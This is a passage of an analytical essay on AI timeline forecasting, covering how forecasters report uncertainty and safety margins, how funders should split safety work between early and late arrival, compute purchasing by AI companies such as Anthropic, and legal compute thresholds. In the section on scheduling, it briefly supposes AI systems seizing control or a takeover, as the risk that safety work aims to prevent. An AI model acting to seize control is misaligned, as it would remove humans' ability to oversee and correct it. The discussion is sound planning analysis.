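She can't claim the same confidence, though. Mendizábal Sanz insists that engineers check their methods against real data, such as experimental results. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* argues that the sampling method is still a robust way to provide assurance when the computer model is imperfect, but nuclear engineers have measurements that show how imperfect it is. Nobody has trained even one transformative model to compare a forecast against. Fifty-nine runs of Cotra's model would have bounded the results of her assumptions, but even a million would not have revealed that she had underrated algorithmic progress.

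Researchers can test parts of a compute forecast by measuring the growth of training compute, the rate of algorithmic progress and the accuracy of scaling laws. For the other parts, such as how long a model's training tasks must be, a percentile is only the forecaster's belief, and she should label it as one.

### Who should add the margin?

The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) notes that a series of expert reports since 1983 have stressed the difference between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. If forecasters could keep the two separate, they would supply probabilities and leave safety margins to the people who act on those probabilities. Philosophers have debated for more than seventy years whether this separation is possible.

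Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, a forecaster who announces that 10^36 FLOP will be enough for transformative AI has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong.

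Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might be contaminated. A doctor vaccinating a child needs to be more certain that the batch is safe than a vet vaccinating a monkey does, so no single verdict suits them both. If scientists report the probability that the batch is safe, each can weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

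Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that giving a probability expresses a degree of belief, which doesn't require accepting any further hypothesis about it.

Jeffrey's argument is particularly strong for compute forecasts, because different people use the same estimate. If a forecaster raises hers to protect a company buying chips, a safety planner who relies on it will prepare too late.

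Finkel argues that no single number is neutral. By the quantile rule, choosing the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, and choosing the median treats them as equally bad. Someone who chooses the most likely value minimises the chance of being wrong but ignores the size of the error. So replacing a cautious figure with a "best" one changes the value judgement but doesn't remove it. This objection doesn't apply to a full distribution, because readers can choose a figure from it according to how bad each kind of error would be for them.

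Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes a harder problem from studies of dioxin, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and the choice made dioxin look more or less dangerous. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows scientists to consider the costs of error when deciding how much evidence is enough, but not to treat wanting a conclusion to be true as evidence for it.

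Compute forecasters make similar choices. Cotra had to decide how much weight to give each anchor and how sharply to cut the probability of small compute requirements. Those decisions would affect her probabilities even if she reported nothing else.

Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) suggests that scientists can avoid hidden value judgements by hedging until a claim is beyond reasonable doubt. If they can't defend a precise probability, they can give a range, or say only that an outcome is possible. A forecaster who can't choose between two sets of weights could publish the result of each, and planners could then look for a plan that does well under both. But if she hedged further and said only that the requirement is between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, planners would have almost no basis for choosing.

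MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment differently. He objects that people who want assessors to weigh the consequences of error base their picture of science on null hypothesis testing, in which a researcher asks how probable the data would be if there were no effect. He thinks this is a poor model of what risk assessors do and what they should do. That may answer Rudner, whose scientist accepts or rejects hypotheses, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the doubtful slides.

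Douglas is right that a forecaster can't avoid judgement, but that doesn't justify leaning to one side. When she chooses an input, she can use the value she finds most credible, show how much another value would change the result, and leave the safety margin to the planner. If she has to take a cautious shortcut because she lacks time or data, she can state which way it shifts the estimate and roughly how far, so that the planner can undo the shift.

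### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Karnofsky published both his original judgement and his adjusted one, which is unusual. He first put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 60 to 65 per cent, then lowered it to 50 per cent because of the burden of proof.

If his unadjusted judgement was 62.5 per cent, or odds of five to three, then lowering it to even odds multiplied the odds by 0.6. A reader who sees only the 50 per cent and is equally wary of bold claims would multiply the odds by 0.6 again and get 37.5 per cent. If a third person relies on the reader's figure and does the same, the probability falls to about 26 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. That figure is close to the lowest probability that Karnofsky said he could sympathise with.

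A safety planner worries about early arrival, so she might adjust the other way. If she divides the odds by 0.6, she gets back to 62.5 per cent. This only cancels Karnofsky's margin against alarmism, although she thinks she has added a margin for safety.

The table shows how these adjustments change the median date. Karnofsky's other probabilities stay at 10 per cent by 2036 and two-thirds by 2100, and the probability is assumed to rise evenly between the given years.

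| Who adjusts the figure | Probability by 2060 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.5% | 2054 |
| Karnofsky | 50% | 2060 |
| Karnofsky, then a reader wary of bold claims | 37.5% | 2077 |
| Karnofsky, then a reader who fears being unprepared | 62.5% | 2054 |

The second adjustment moves the median much further than the first, because Karnofsky's probability rises slowly after 2060.

Both mistakes were familiar in environmental policy. Finkel noted that officials sometimes mistook an upper bound for a central estimate and then inflated it again. Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected the opposite reaction, that officials who knew estimates were inflated would discount them by an amount they chose themselves.

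Karnofsky might have had a good reason to lower his probability. If dramatic predictions fail more often than the people making them expect, then 50 per cent is a better estimate and readers shouldn't raise it again. But his burden of proof is a rule about attention and money, so he could have published 60 to 65 per cent and said separately how much evidence he wanted before anyone moved resources.

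He published both the adjusted and unadjusted figures for 2060, so readers can reverse the adjustment for that year, but they can't for 2036 or 2100 because he gives no unadjusted figures for them.

### Reporting the centre, the edges and the reasons

A forecaster who publishes a single year leaves readers to guess whether it is the most likely year, the median or a late possibility. Someone could truthfully report Kokotajlo's forecast as "most likely 2028", "an even chance by 2030" or "possibly after 2050", and each would give readers a very different impression.

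In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that much of the disagreement about timelines arises this way. His own forecast fits both the worried claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and the more conservative claim that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few.

Forecasters who name a single year can also lose credibility even if they were right about the odds. Academics may give a year as their median, but Ord thinks most people take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened. By Kokotajlo's own figures, there is a 73 per cent chance that the AI he describes will not have arrived by the end of 2028. Ord expects this problem in 2027, because many news outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a precise prediction when its authors had meant it as an illustration.

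Ord imagines a clever policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's whole distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "4 years". But it seems risky to give that summary to the ministers Ord worries about, who would take it as permission to pick a convenient date. One sentence can convey Kokotajlo's forecast, including its early and late extremes: a one in ten chance by 2027, an even chance by 2030, and a more than one in ten chance of arrival after 2050.

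The National Research Council wanted summaries in written reports to include a percentile, the mean and variance, and a statement of possible errors and biases. A compute forecaster could replace the mean, which can be infinite for AI dates, with a low and a high percentile, and add a line about safety margins. The form below does this for the invented forecast.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Effective compute reaches the amount that would suffice for transformative AI |
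| Centre | Median of 5.0 years from now, at 10^32 FLOP with today's methods |
| Edges | 10% chance within 1.2 years; 10% chance of more than 8.8 years |
| Safety margin included | None, in the inputs or the result |
| Why it could be early | Better methods reduce the requirement faster than expected, or someone already has an undisclosed one |
| Why it could be late | Models need very long training tasks, or developers run out of money or electricity |
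| Left out | Uncertainty about growth, and any time needed to build the system once compute is sufficient |
| What would change it | If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year instead of tenfold, the median moves to 9.0 years |

A forecaster who has adjusted her figures should put both the original and the adjusted number in the margin row, with her reason for the change. Readers who accept the reason can use the adjusted number as it stands, and others can start from the original.

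## Scheduling safety work for early and late arrival

A funder with a sound probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive still has to decide which safety projects to pay for this year. Some can help within months and others take a decade, and she can rarely afford them all. Ord's essay for Forethought is mainly about this decision.

His distribution is broad, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years, so he rejects both picking a convenient date and waiting for the experts to agree. Only the bluntest measures will be left by the time they do.

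Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, civil society and academics hedge too little. He is less sure about people who already work on AI safety, who are hedging strongly, and he suspects that some have gone further and are betting on an early date. One reader of the essay disagreed, saying that researchers who study AI problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) almost never ask how to solve those problems if AI comes soon.

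If transformative AI arrives early, in 2028, the US president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as today. If it arrives in 2035, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed the politics of AI. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans tailored to the people now in charge.

Late arrival also leaves time for projects that grow slowly. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to help the poorest. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He chose a successful example, and most new organisations never grow like that. Still, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once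 they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

### Where effort counts for most

Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's essay but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. This is partly because he finds it likely. As well as his 50 per cent chance of fully automated AI research within five years, he gives about 25 per cent within two and a half. (These are close to his figures before he adjusts for other experts' views, which would make his median somewhat later.)

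He also thinks effort achieves more if AI comes early, because few people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater when the world has had less time to prepare, and it is easier to design useful work for a world much like today's. He expects work aimed at early dates to stay useful if AI comes late more often than the reverse. Another reader was sceptical because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead, arguing that AI is coming soon and so careful developers must be at the front. Such racing does harm if AI would otherwise have come late. This is a good objection to building more powerful AI, but it has little force against research on safeguards.

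Greenblatt's case combines how likely a scenario is, how much a given piece of work would help in it, and how much work other people will do on it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives each of these its own term:

value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how useful a unit of today's work would be in it, and r is the total work everyone will have done by the time they need a solution. More total work makes each extra unit less valuable. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, each doubling of the total should add roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more researcher then helps about ten times as much in a field of ten people as in a field of a hundred.

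Cotton-Barratt counted the next 20 years as early and the following five decades as late. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and used the medians. Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, today's work was 1.5 times as useful for it, and late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The estimates therefore made early work about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought late arrival more than four times as likely. Between five and eight people supplied each estimate, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest answers gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Combining the extremes exaggerates the range, but Cotton-Barratt warns that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

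He also tried a model in which work attracts more work. If a recruiter makes a field 1 per cent larger today, it stays 1 per cent larger however long AI takes, so the total r no longer matters. The result depends instead on how much work people have already done, and the median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much as early arrival. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about half again as valuable. So the formula favours early arrival for research that people will use directly, and late arrival for building up the field. An earlier paper by Ord likewise recommends devoting more of the first decade to setting direction, improving skills and recruiting.

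These inputs are now eleven years old. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, and a forecaster with Ord's median of 2038 would put nearly half of the probability in that period, which strengthens the case for early work. But Ord also sees many more calls for work on very early arrival than on late arrival, which suggests that the early scenario is less neglected than it was.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether greater danger makes early work more valuable. Preventing AI from seizing control is worth more if humanity would then use its freedom well. MacAskill and Taylor each considered three dates when AI research might be fully automated, and estimated how good the future would be without a takeover on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future.

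| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill rate AI arrival in 2027 lower than arrival in 2035 mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower than 2035 because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence by then. To be as valuable as work for 2035, work for 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29 per cent more on Taylor's figures, or 54 per cent more on MacAskill's. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because spending large sums well takes years, so funders should aim closer to 2035. For work on improving the future rather than preventing a takeover,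 Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour 2045.

The numbers deserve little trust. MacAskill and Taylor say that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 highest, and Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. But a funder can accept their reasoning without the numbers. Of the objections to his own view, Greenblatt has most sympathy for a similar argument that much of the effort should go into improving the future and that such work achieves more if AI comes late. He doesn't currently agree with either claim, though he is very uncertain.

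Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that the level of danger can also favour planning for either early or late arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may find that most of the remaining danger comes from unusually early arrival, which is a reason to work on that case. Late arrival may matter more to someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, because they may believe it offers the only real chance of success.

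### Dividing ten units of effort

A funder who can split her effort doesn't have to decide which scenario matters most. Suppose she has ten units to spend, and AI arrives early with probability p and late otherwise. Other people will have done 1 unit of relevant work if it comes early and 9 if it comes late, because they will have had longer. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. For simplicity, work aimed at one scenario is useless in the other. If she puts x units into early arrival, her benefit is proportional to

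p × ln(1 + x) + (1 − p) × ln(19 − x)

leaving out a constant. The best split is the one where another unit would help equally on either side:

p / (1 + x) = (1 − p) / (19 − x)

x = 20p − 1

The 20 units are everyone's work, including hers. She should therefore do enough work on early arrival that, together with what others will do, its share of the 20 units matches its probability. With a 30 per cent chance of early arrival, she puts 5 units into each scenario. With a 15 per cent chance, she puts 2 into early arrival and 8 into late.

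If she picks a single planning date and puts all ten units into it, planning for early arrival is better than planning for late arrival when the chance of early arrival is above about 24 per cent.

| Chance of early arrival | Best split (early : late) | With a single planning date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 : 1 | All on early |
| 30% | 5 : 5 | All on early |
| 20% | 3 : 7 | All on late |
| 15% | 2 : 8 | All on late |
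| 5% | 0 : 10 | All on late |

If her estimate falls from 25 to 23 per cent, the best split changes by less than half a unit, but the single-date plan moves all ten units from one scenario to the other. Splitting also reduces the loss from a wrong estimate. If she thinks the chance is 30 per cent and it is really 15, the even split loses about 9 per cent of the benefit she could have had, while putting everything on early arrival loses about half.

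Ord's five-year probability of 20 per cent gives 3 units for early arrival, and Greenblatt's 50 per cent gives 9. Splitting the work doesn't remove this disagreement, although their different milestones account for some of it. If work on early arrival is 1.5 times as useful, as Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed, the best amount rises from 5 units to 6.8 at a probability of 30 per cent, and from 2 to 3.2 at 15 per cent.

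The funder in this example controls half of all the work, but a single researcher controls almost none of it and should usually put everything into one scenario. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 20 per cent and the whole field will do 20 units of work, so that 4 should go to early arrival. A researcher with one unit to give should work on early arrival if others have committed only 2 units to it, and on late arrival if they have committed 5, even though her forecast is the same in both cases. Ord can therefore urge ministers to prepare for early arrival and safety researchers to consider longer projects without contradicting himself.

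Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very early dates, and high-school students more on later ones, even if they all agree on how likely each date is.

### The costs of preparing too early

A funder who prepares for early AI may lose credibility if it arrives late. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of someone working on a scenario with a 1 per cent chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, it will usually seem afterwards that there was never any chance, and it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. He thought this fear kept people away from early scenarios, and on balance he wanted more work on them. But he warned that if such work grew large and seemed to express confidence in an early date, people might stop listening before AI arrived. Funders can reduce that risk by presenting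 the work as insurance against a one-in-five chance of early arrival, instead of tying it to a particular year.

Early preparation can also exhaust the people doing it. Ord says that nobody knows whether the race against AI is "a sprint or a marathon". Suppose a team working at full speed produces 1.5 units of work a year but burns out after two years, while a steady team produces 1 unit a year indefinitely. The steady team catches up after three years. Ord's distribution gives about a 90 per cent chance that AI takes at least three years to arrive, so sprinting makes sense mainly for work that would be useless if it came later.

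Focusing only on urgent research also means that long projects don't get started. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Growth at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. A funder who moves every recruiter and teacher onto urgent research gives up some of that growth.

As with Ord's book, a slow project has the higher expected value if, when completed in time, it would be worth more than 1 / (1 − P) times as much as the best quick alternative, where P is the chance that AI arrives before the project produces results. For a five-year project, this threshold is 1.25 times with Ord's probability and 2 times with Greenblatt's, so they would disagree only about projects worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the quick alternative. The quick alternative may deserve extra weight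 because it is neglected now, and Ord concedes that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

Some work is useful whenever AI arrives. Forethought's example is research aimed at early scenarios, which also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI takes longer. At the best split in the ten-unit example, another specialised unit adds the same expected benefit on either side, but it helps in only one scenario. A unit that helps in both is therefore better if it is more than half as useful in each as a specialised unit would be. This test holds for any probability at which the funder would support both scenarios, so she can apply it without settling on one.

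Long-term research may be useful even if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could direct a capable future AI to continue a research agenda that humans had barely begun. Without the agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This makes decades-long research more attractive under early arrival dates, but only if developers are willing to devote AI labour to it and can trust the results.

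Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from plans for early arrival to plans for late arrival than the other way round, because late arrival leaves time to make new plans. Community building is an exception, since it takes years of consecutive steps and nobody can rush it at the end.

In a spending model from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, strategies that do well in many different scenarios also call for faster spending, so a flexible plan need not be slow. With a median arrival date of 2030 and a moderately difficult safety problem, the best schedule did 39 per cent better than spending at a constant low rate, compared with less than 2 per cent better with a median of 2050 and a hard problem. The 2050 results are less reliable because the model handles research by other people poorly, and that research is one of the main considerations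 in the debate about late arrival.

### Triggers and lead times

A funder who prepares in stages needs to decide in advance what evidence will make her expand the team. It should be something she can observe, such as a level of training compute or a task that AI can complete.

The trigger has to come early enough to cover the full lead time of the work it starts. Suppose experienced staff need 1.2 years to produce safeguards, and the funder needs another 0.3 years to confirm the signal and approve the money, for a total of 1.5 years. In the invented forecast, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so it rises about 32-fold in that time. To have safeguards ready when compute reaches 10^30 FLOP, the forecast's 25th percentile, the funder has to act when it reaches 10^28.5. If she sets the trigger at 10^30, the safeguards will be ready 1.5 years late.

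The right trigger also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew fiftyfold a year, she would have to act at about 10^27.5 FLOP, but if it grew only 3.6-fold, she could wait until 10^29.2. When she doesn't know which rate to expect, she can set the trigger for fast growth and accept that her staff would be ready about three years too soon if growth turned out to be 3.6-fold.

Some work takes so long that no trigger would come early enough to start it. The doctoral students in the opening example take five years, so the funder must recruit them today to have them ready by the median date. The 10th percentile date is only fourteen months away, and after the approval delay even the experienced staff would be ready about four months too late for it. She has to start such projects without waiting for a trigger, accept that they will be late for some dates, or find a faster substitute.

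Triggers based on what AI can do have the same problem. The AI Futures Project guesses that AI will begin seriously improving itself when it can complete tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and the funder acts when it reaches one week. AI would reach three-week tasks about six months later and three-month tasks about fifteen months later. She needs eighteen months, so she would be late in both cases. To be ready for three-week tasks, she would have to act when AI could complete tasks of about five hours. According to Alexander, AI was close to completing some day-long tasks in early 2026, so it has probably passed that point already.

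The more likely early arrival is, the more reliable the trigger must be. In the earlier table of losses, preparing at once lost 20 in every scenario. The staged plan lost 35 under early arrival if the team expanded in time, and 80 if it could not. With a 20 per cent chance of early arrival, the staged plan is better if the trigger gives enough warning more than about 27 per cent of the time. With a 40 per cent chance, that threshold rises to 93 per cent. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which become more common as the funder makes the trigger more sensitive. A funder who thinks early arrival is fairly likely should therefore rely less on triggers and do more of the work now.

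Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says AI companies plan to redirect AI labour to alignment and security in "crunch time", when AI is rapidly improving itself, but none has committed to a particular share. He adds that competitive pressure at that point could be irresistible. For outsiders to rely on such a plan, a company would need to name the measurement that triggers the switch, the share of AI labour it will move and the person with authority to order it. It would also need to switch early enough for the redirected work to produce safeguards before the company needs them.

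## Buying compute and setting compute limits in law

Safety planners mostly worry that transformative AI will arrive early, but a late arrival is often the greater risk for a company that buys the chips. The company must reserve data centres a year or two before they open, and it still has to pay for them if revenue is slow to arrive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much capacity erodes a company's profit margin, while buying too little leaves it unable to serve its customers, who may leave for a rival.

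### How much to order

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. *The Newsvendor Problem*, a teaching page, traces it to Edgeworth in 1888. The solution is the quantile rule for choosing a readiness date, applied to a quantity:

F(Q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

Here Q is the best order size and F(Q) is the probability that demand is no higher than Q. The term c_u is the profit lost on each missing unit, and c_o is the loss on each unused unit.

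Suppose a unit of computing costs the company 1 and earns 1.6 if a customer uses it. The company forgoes a profit of 0.6 on each unit it is short and loses 1 on each unused unit, so it should order up to the 37.5th percentile of demand. If a used unit earns 4, the company forgoes 3 on each unit it is short, and the best order is the 75th percentile. Ordering the median is best only if a used unit earns exactly twice its cost.

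Both losses depend on what the company can do once it discovers its mistake. If it can rent out idle chips for half their cost, an unused unit loses only 0.5, and the best order at a revenue of 1.6 rises from the 37.5th percentile to about the 55th. If it can buy extra capacity at the last minute for 1.5, a missing unit costs it only the extra 0.5, and the best order at a revenue of 4 falls from the 75th percentile to the 33rd. But last-minute capacity may not be available when every AI company is short of compute at once.

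The rule also assumes that the company survives its mistakes. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, each unit costs 1 and earns 4, and the company fails if it loses more than 10. By the simple rule it would order 75, and it would fail if demand came in below about 16. If failure destroys a business worth 400, the expected profit from an order of Q units, for any Q above 10, is

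3Q − Q²/50 − 400 × (Q − 10)/400

The first two terms are the expected profit without bankruptcy. The last is the value of the business multiplied by the chance of losing it. The total is highest at Q = 50, so the company should order 50, the median, which cuts its chance of failure from 16 to 10 per cent. A company that could absorb a loss of 60 should order 60, and one that could absorb 75 could ignore bankruptcy.

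### Amodei's trillion dollars

Amodei described a real version of this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) covered in February. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. Amodei said if it did, even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company. Revenue would be only $250 billion with fivefold growth, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

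Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast of roughly even odds that AI comparable to a country of geniuses will exist within one to three years, and asked why Amodei wasn't buying as much compute as possible. Amodei answered that he is less sure how soon customers will pay for such AI. Large revenues might follow in a year or two, or conceivably in five.

Amodei can therefore expect transformative AI to arrive early and still order chips on the assumption that revenue will come late. Patel's best objection was that a company with such AI could use it for its own research, and that a rival with a trillion dollars of compute would have an advantage. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain but thought the rival might go bankrupt first. His answer is convincing for a company that has to pay its bills from AI revenue, but less so for one that can cover years of losses from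 another business.

He said Anthropic had bought enough to serve fairly strong growth, but not the full tenfold.

### What demand did in 2026

In May, VentureBeat quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold annual growth "and yet we saw 80x". In February he had said that the company's compute purchases wouldn't cover tenfold growth, so it may have ordered less than the plan required. The 80-fold figure is an annualised rate for the first quarter. Revenue and usage roughly tripled in those three months, while the plan implied 1.8-fold growth, so demand ended the quarter about 1.7 times as high as planned.

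| | Growth in the quarter | If it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan | 1.8-fold | 10-fold |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.0-fold | 80-fold |
| Second quarter | 2.4-fold | 35-fold |
| Third quarter | 1.5-fold | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows use the quarterly revenue growth in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). By the third quarter, growth had fallen below the fivefold rate that Amodei said would ruin a buyer who had counted on tenfold. Anthropic was still ahead of its plan because the two fast quarters had raised revenue to about $68 billion a year, compared with about $43 billion under steady tenfold growth. But a buyer who had placed a two-year order based on the first quarter's growth would have been in serious trouble.

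Ordering too little compute was expensive for Anthropic but survivable. Its customers ran into usage limits and outages, and according to Fortune (2026), the shortage pushed it into a deal with its rival Elon Musk. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long contracts. It then reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The shortage alone doesn't explain that loss, which included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

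Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute as $2.08 in the second quarter. By the newsvendor rule, that would justify ordering up to about the 52nd percentile of demand. Each dollar spent on compute that serves customers brought in about $6.80 in the first half of the year, which would justify ordering up to the 85th percentile. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because customers would leave if Anthropic stopped training new models. Both figures are averages, though, and the rule depends on the revenue from one more unit. In early 2025 the ratio was only $0.40, which would have justified ordering nothing under the rule, but Anthropic was buying compute for customers it didn't yet have.

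A company that orders too much compute can also get some value from the surplus by using it for research. Amodei explained that researchers get the idle chips if demand is lower than expected, and get fewer chips if demand is high. This makes a larger order more attractive, but the extra research may take years to earn anything, so it doesn't help the company pay this year's bills.

### Bigger orders, and who pays if they are wrong

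Anthropic has since committed to far more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. The rest averages about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, or 1.7 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic is therefore relying on further growth, but much less than the trillion-dollar order would have required.

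Not all of the money is firmly owed. Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing. Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March, but it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

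OpenAI has also raised its planned spending on compute, from the $600 billion target it gave investors in February to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Its cash burn forecast improved in the meantime, so the increase may reflect higher expected revenue and not just a greater appetite for risk. OpenAI expects annual revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*), or about 77 per cent a year, far below Amodei's tenfold. The $856 billion is slightly more than all the revenue OpenAI expects over the period, so the company needs outside money even if its forecast is right.

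A company's suppliers may carry part of the risk of a large compute order. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Such guarantees make large orders easier to finance. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. But the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted by UA.News, warns that guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial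 system.

These commercial losses fall mainly on people who chose to invest, lend or supply. A catastrophe caused by an AI system could harm people who had no part in the decision, and bankruptcy proceedings could not undo that harm. When Amodei said that Anthropic was behaving responsibly about compute, he meant that it had thought carefully about its finances. A small chip order may protect shareholders, but it is little evidence of whether the models trained on those chips will be safe.

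The newsvendor rule also leaves out harm to the public. If a unit that earns 4 does an expected 1 of harm to outsiders when used, the company's best order is still the 75th percentile of demand, but the best order for society is the 67th.

### Where legislators draw the line

Legislators can make developers give more weight to that harm by imposing duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. For this threshold, a low figure is the cautious choice.

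Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess its risks, report incidents, and take precautions that include cybersecurity. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a later framework for export controls used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration withdrew both. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier AI, so a developer has to check each law's definitions.

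*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes much lower limits. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training from 10^22 FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Governments can't recall the many large models that developers have already released for anyone to download, but they might be able to stop people from substantially improving them.

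The counts in this table come from the draft treaty and from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which extrapolates past growth to the end of 2028. The paper's ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

| Training compute | Who chose the line | Models above it in 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty | 50 to 100 | No forecast |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | About 30 | 165 (103 to 306) |
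| 10^26 FLOP | Withdrawn US rules | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

Grok 4 is above all three lines and used about 500 times as much compute as the draft treaty would allow.

### Too low or too high

A low compute threshold covers many harmless models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. If the threshold is set at the frontier, some models below it may already be dangerous.

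Where the law should set a compute limit depends on what the limit triggers. In the earlier example of a company that can't rule out danger, safeguards were worthwhile above a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and withholding it only above a 40 per cent chance. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 1 per cent at 10^25 FLOP and rises in proportion to compute. Legal duties that cost as much and prevent as much harm as those safeguards should then start at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a ban that matches withholding the model in both respects should start at 4 × 10^26.

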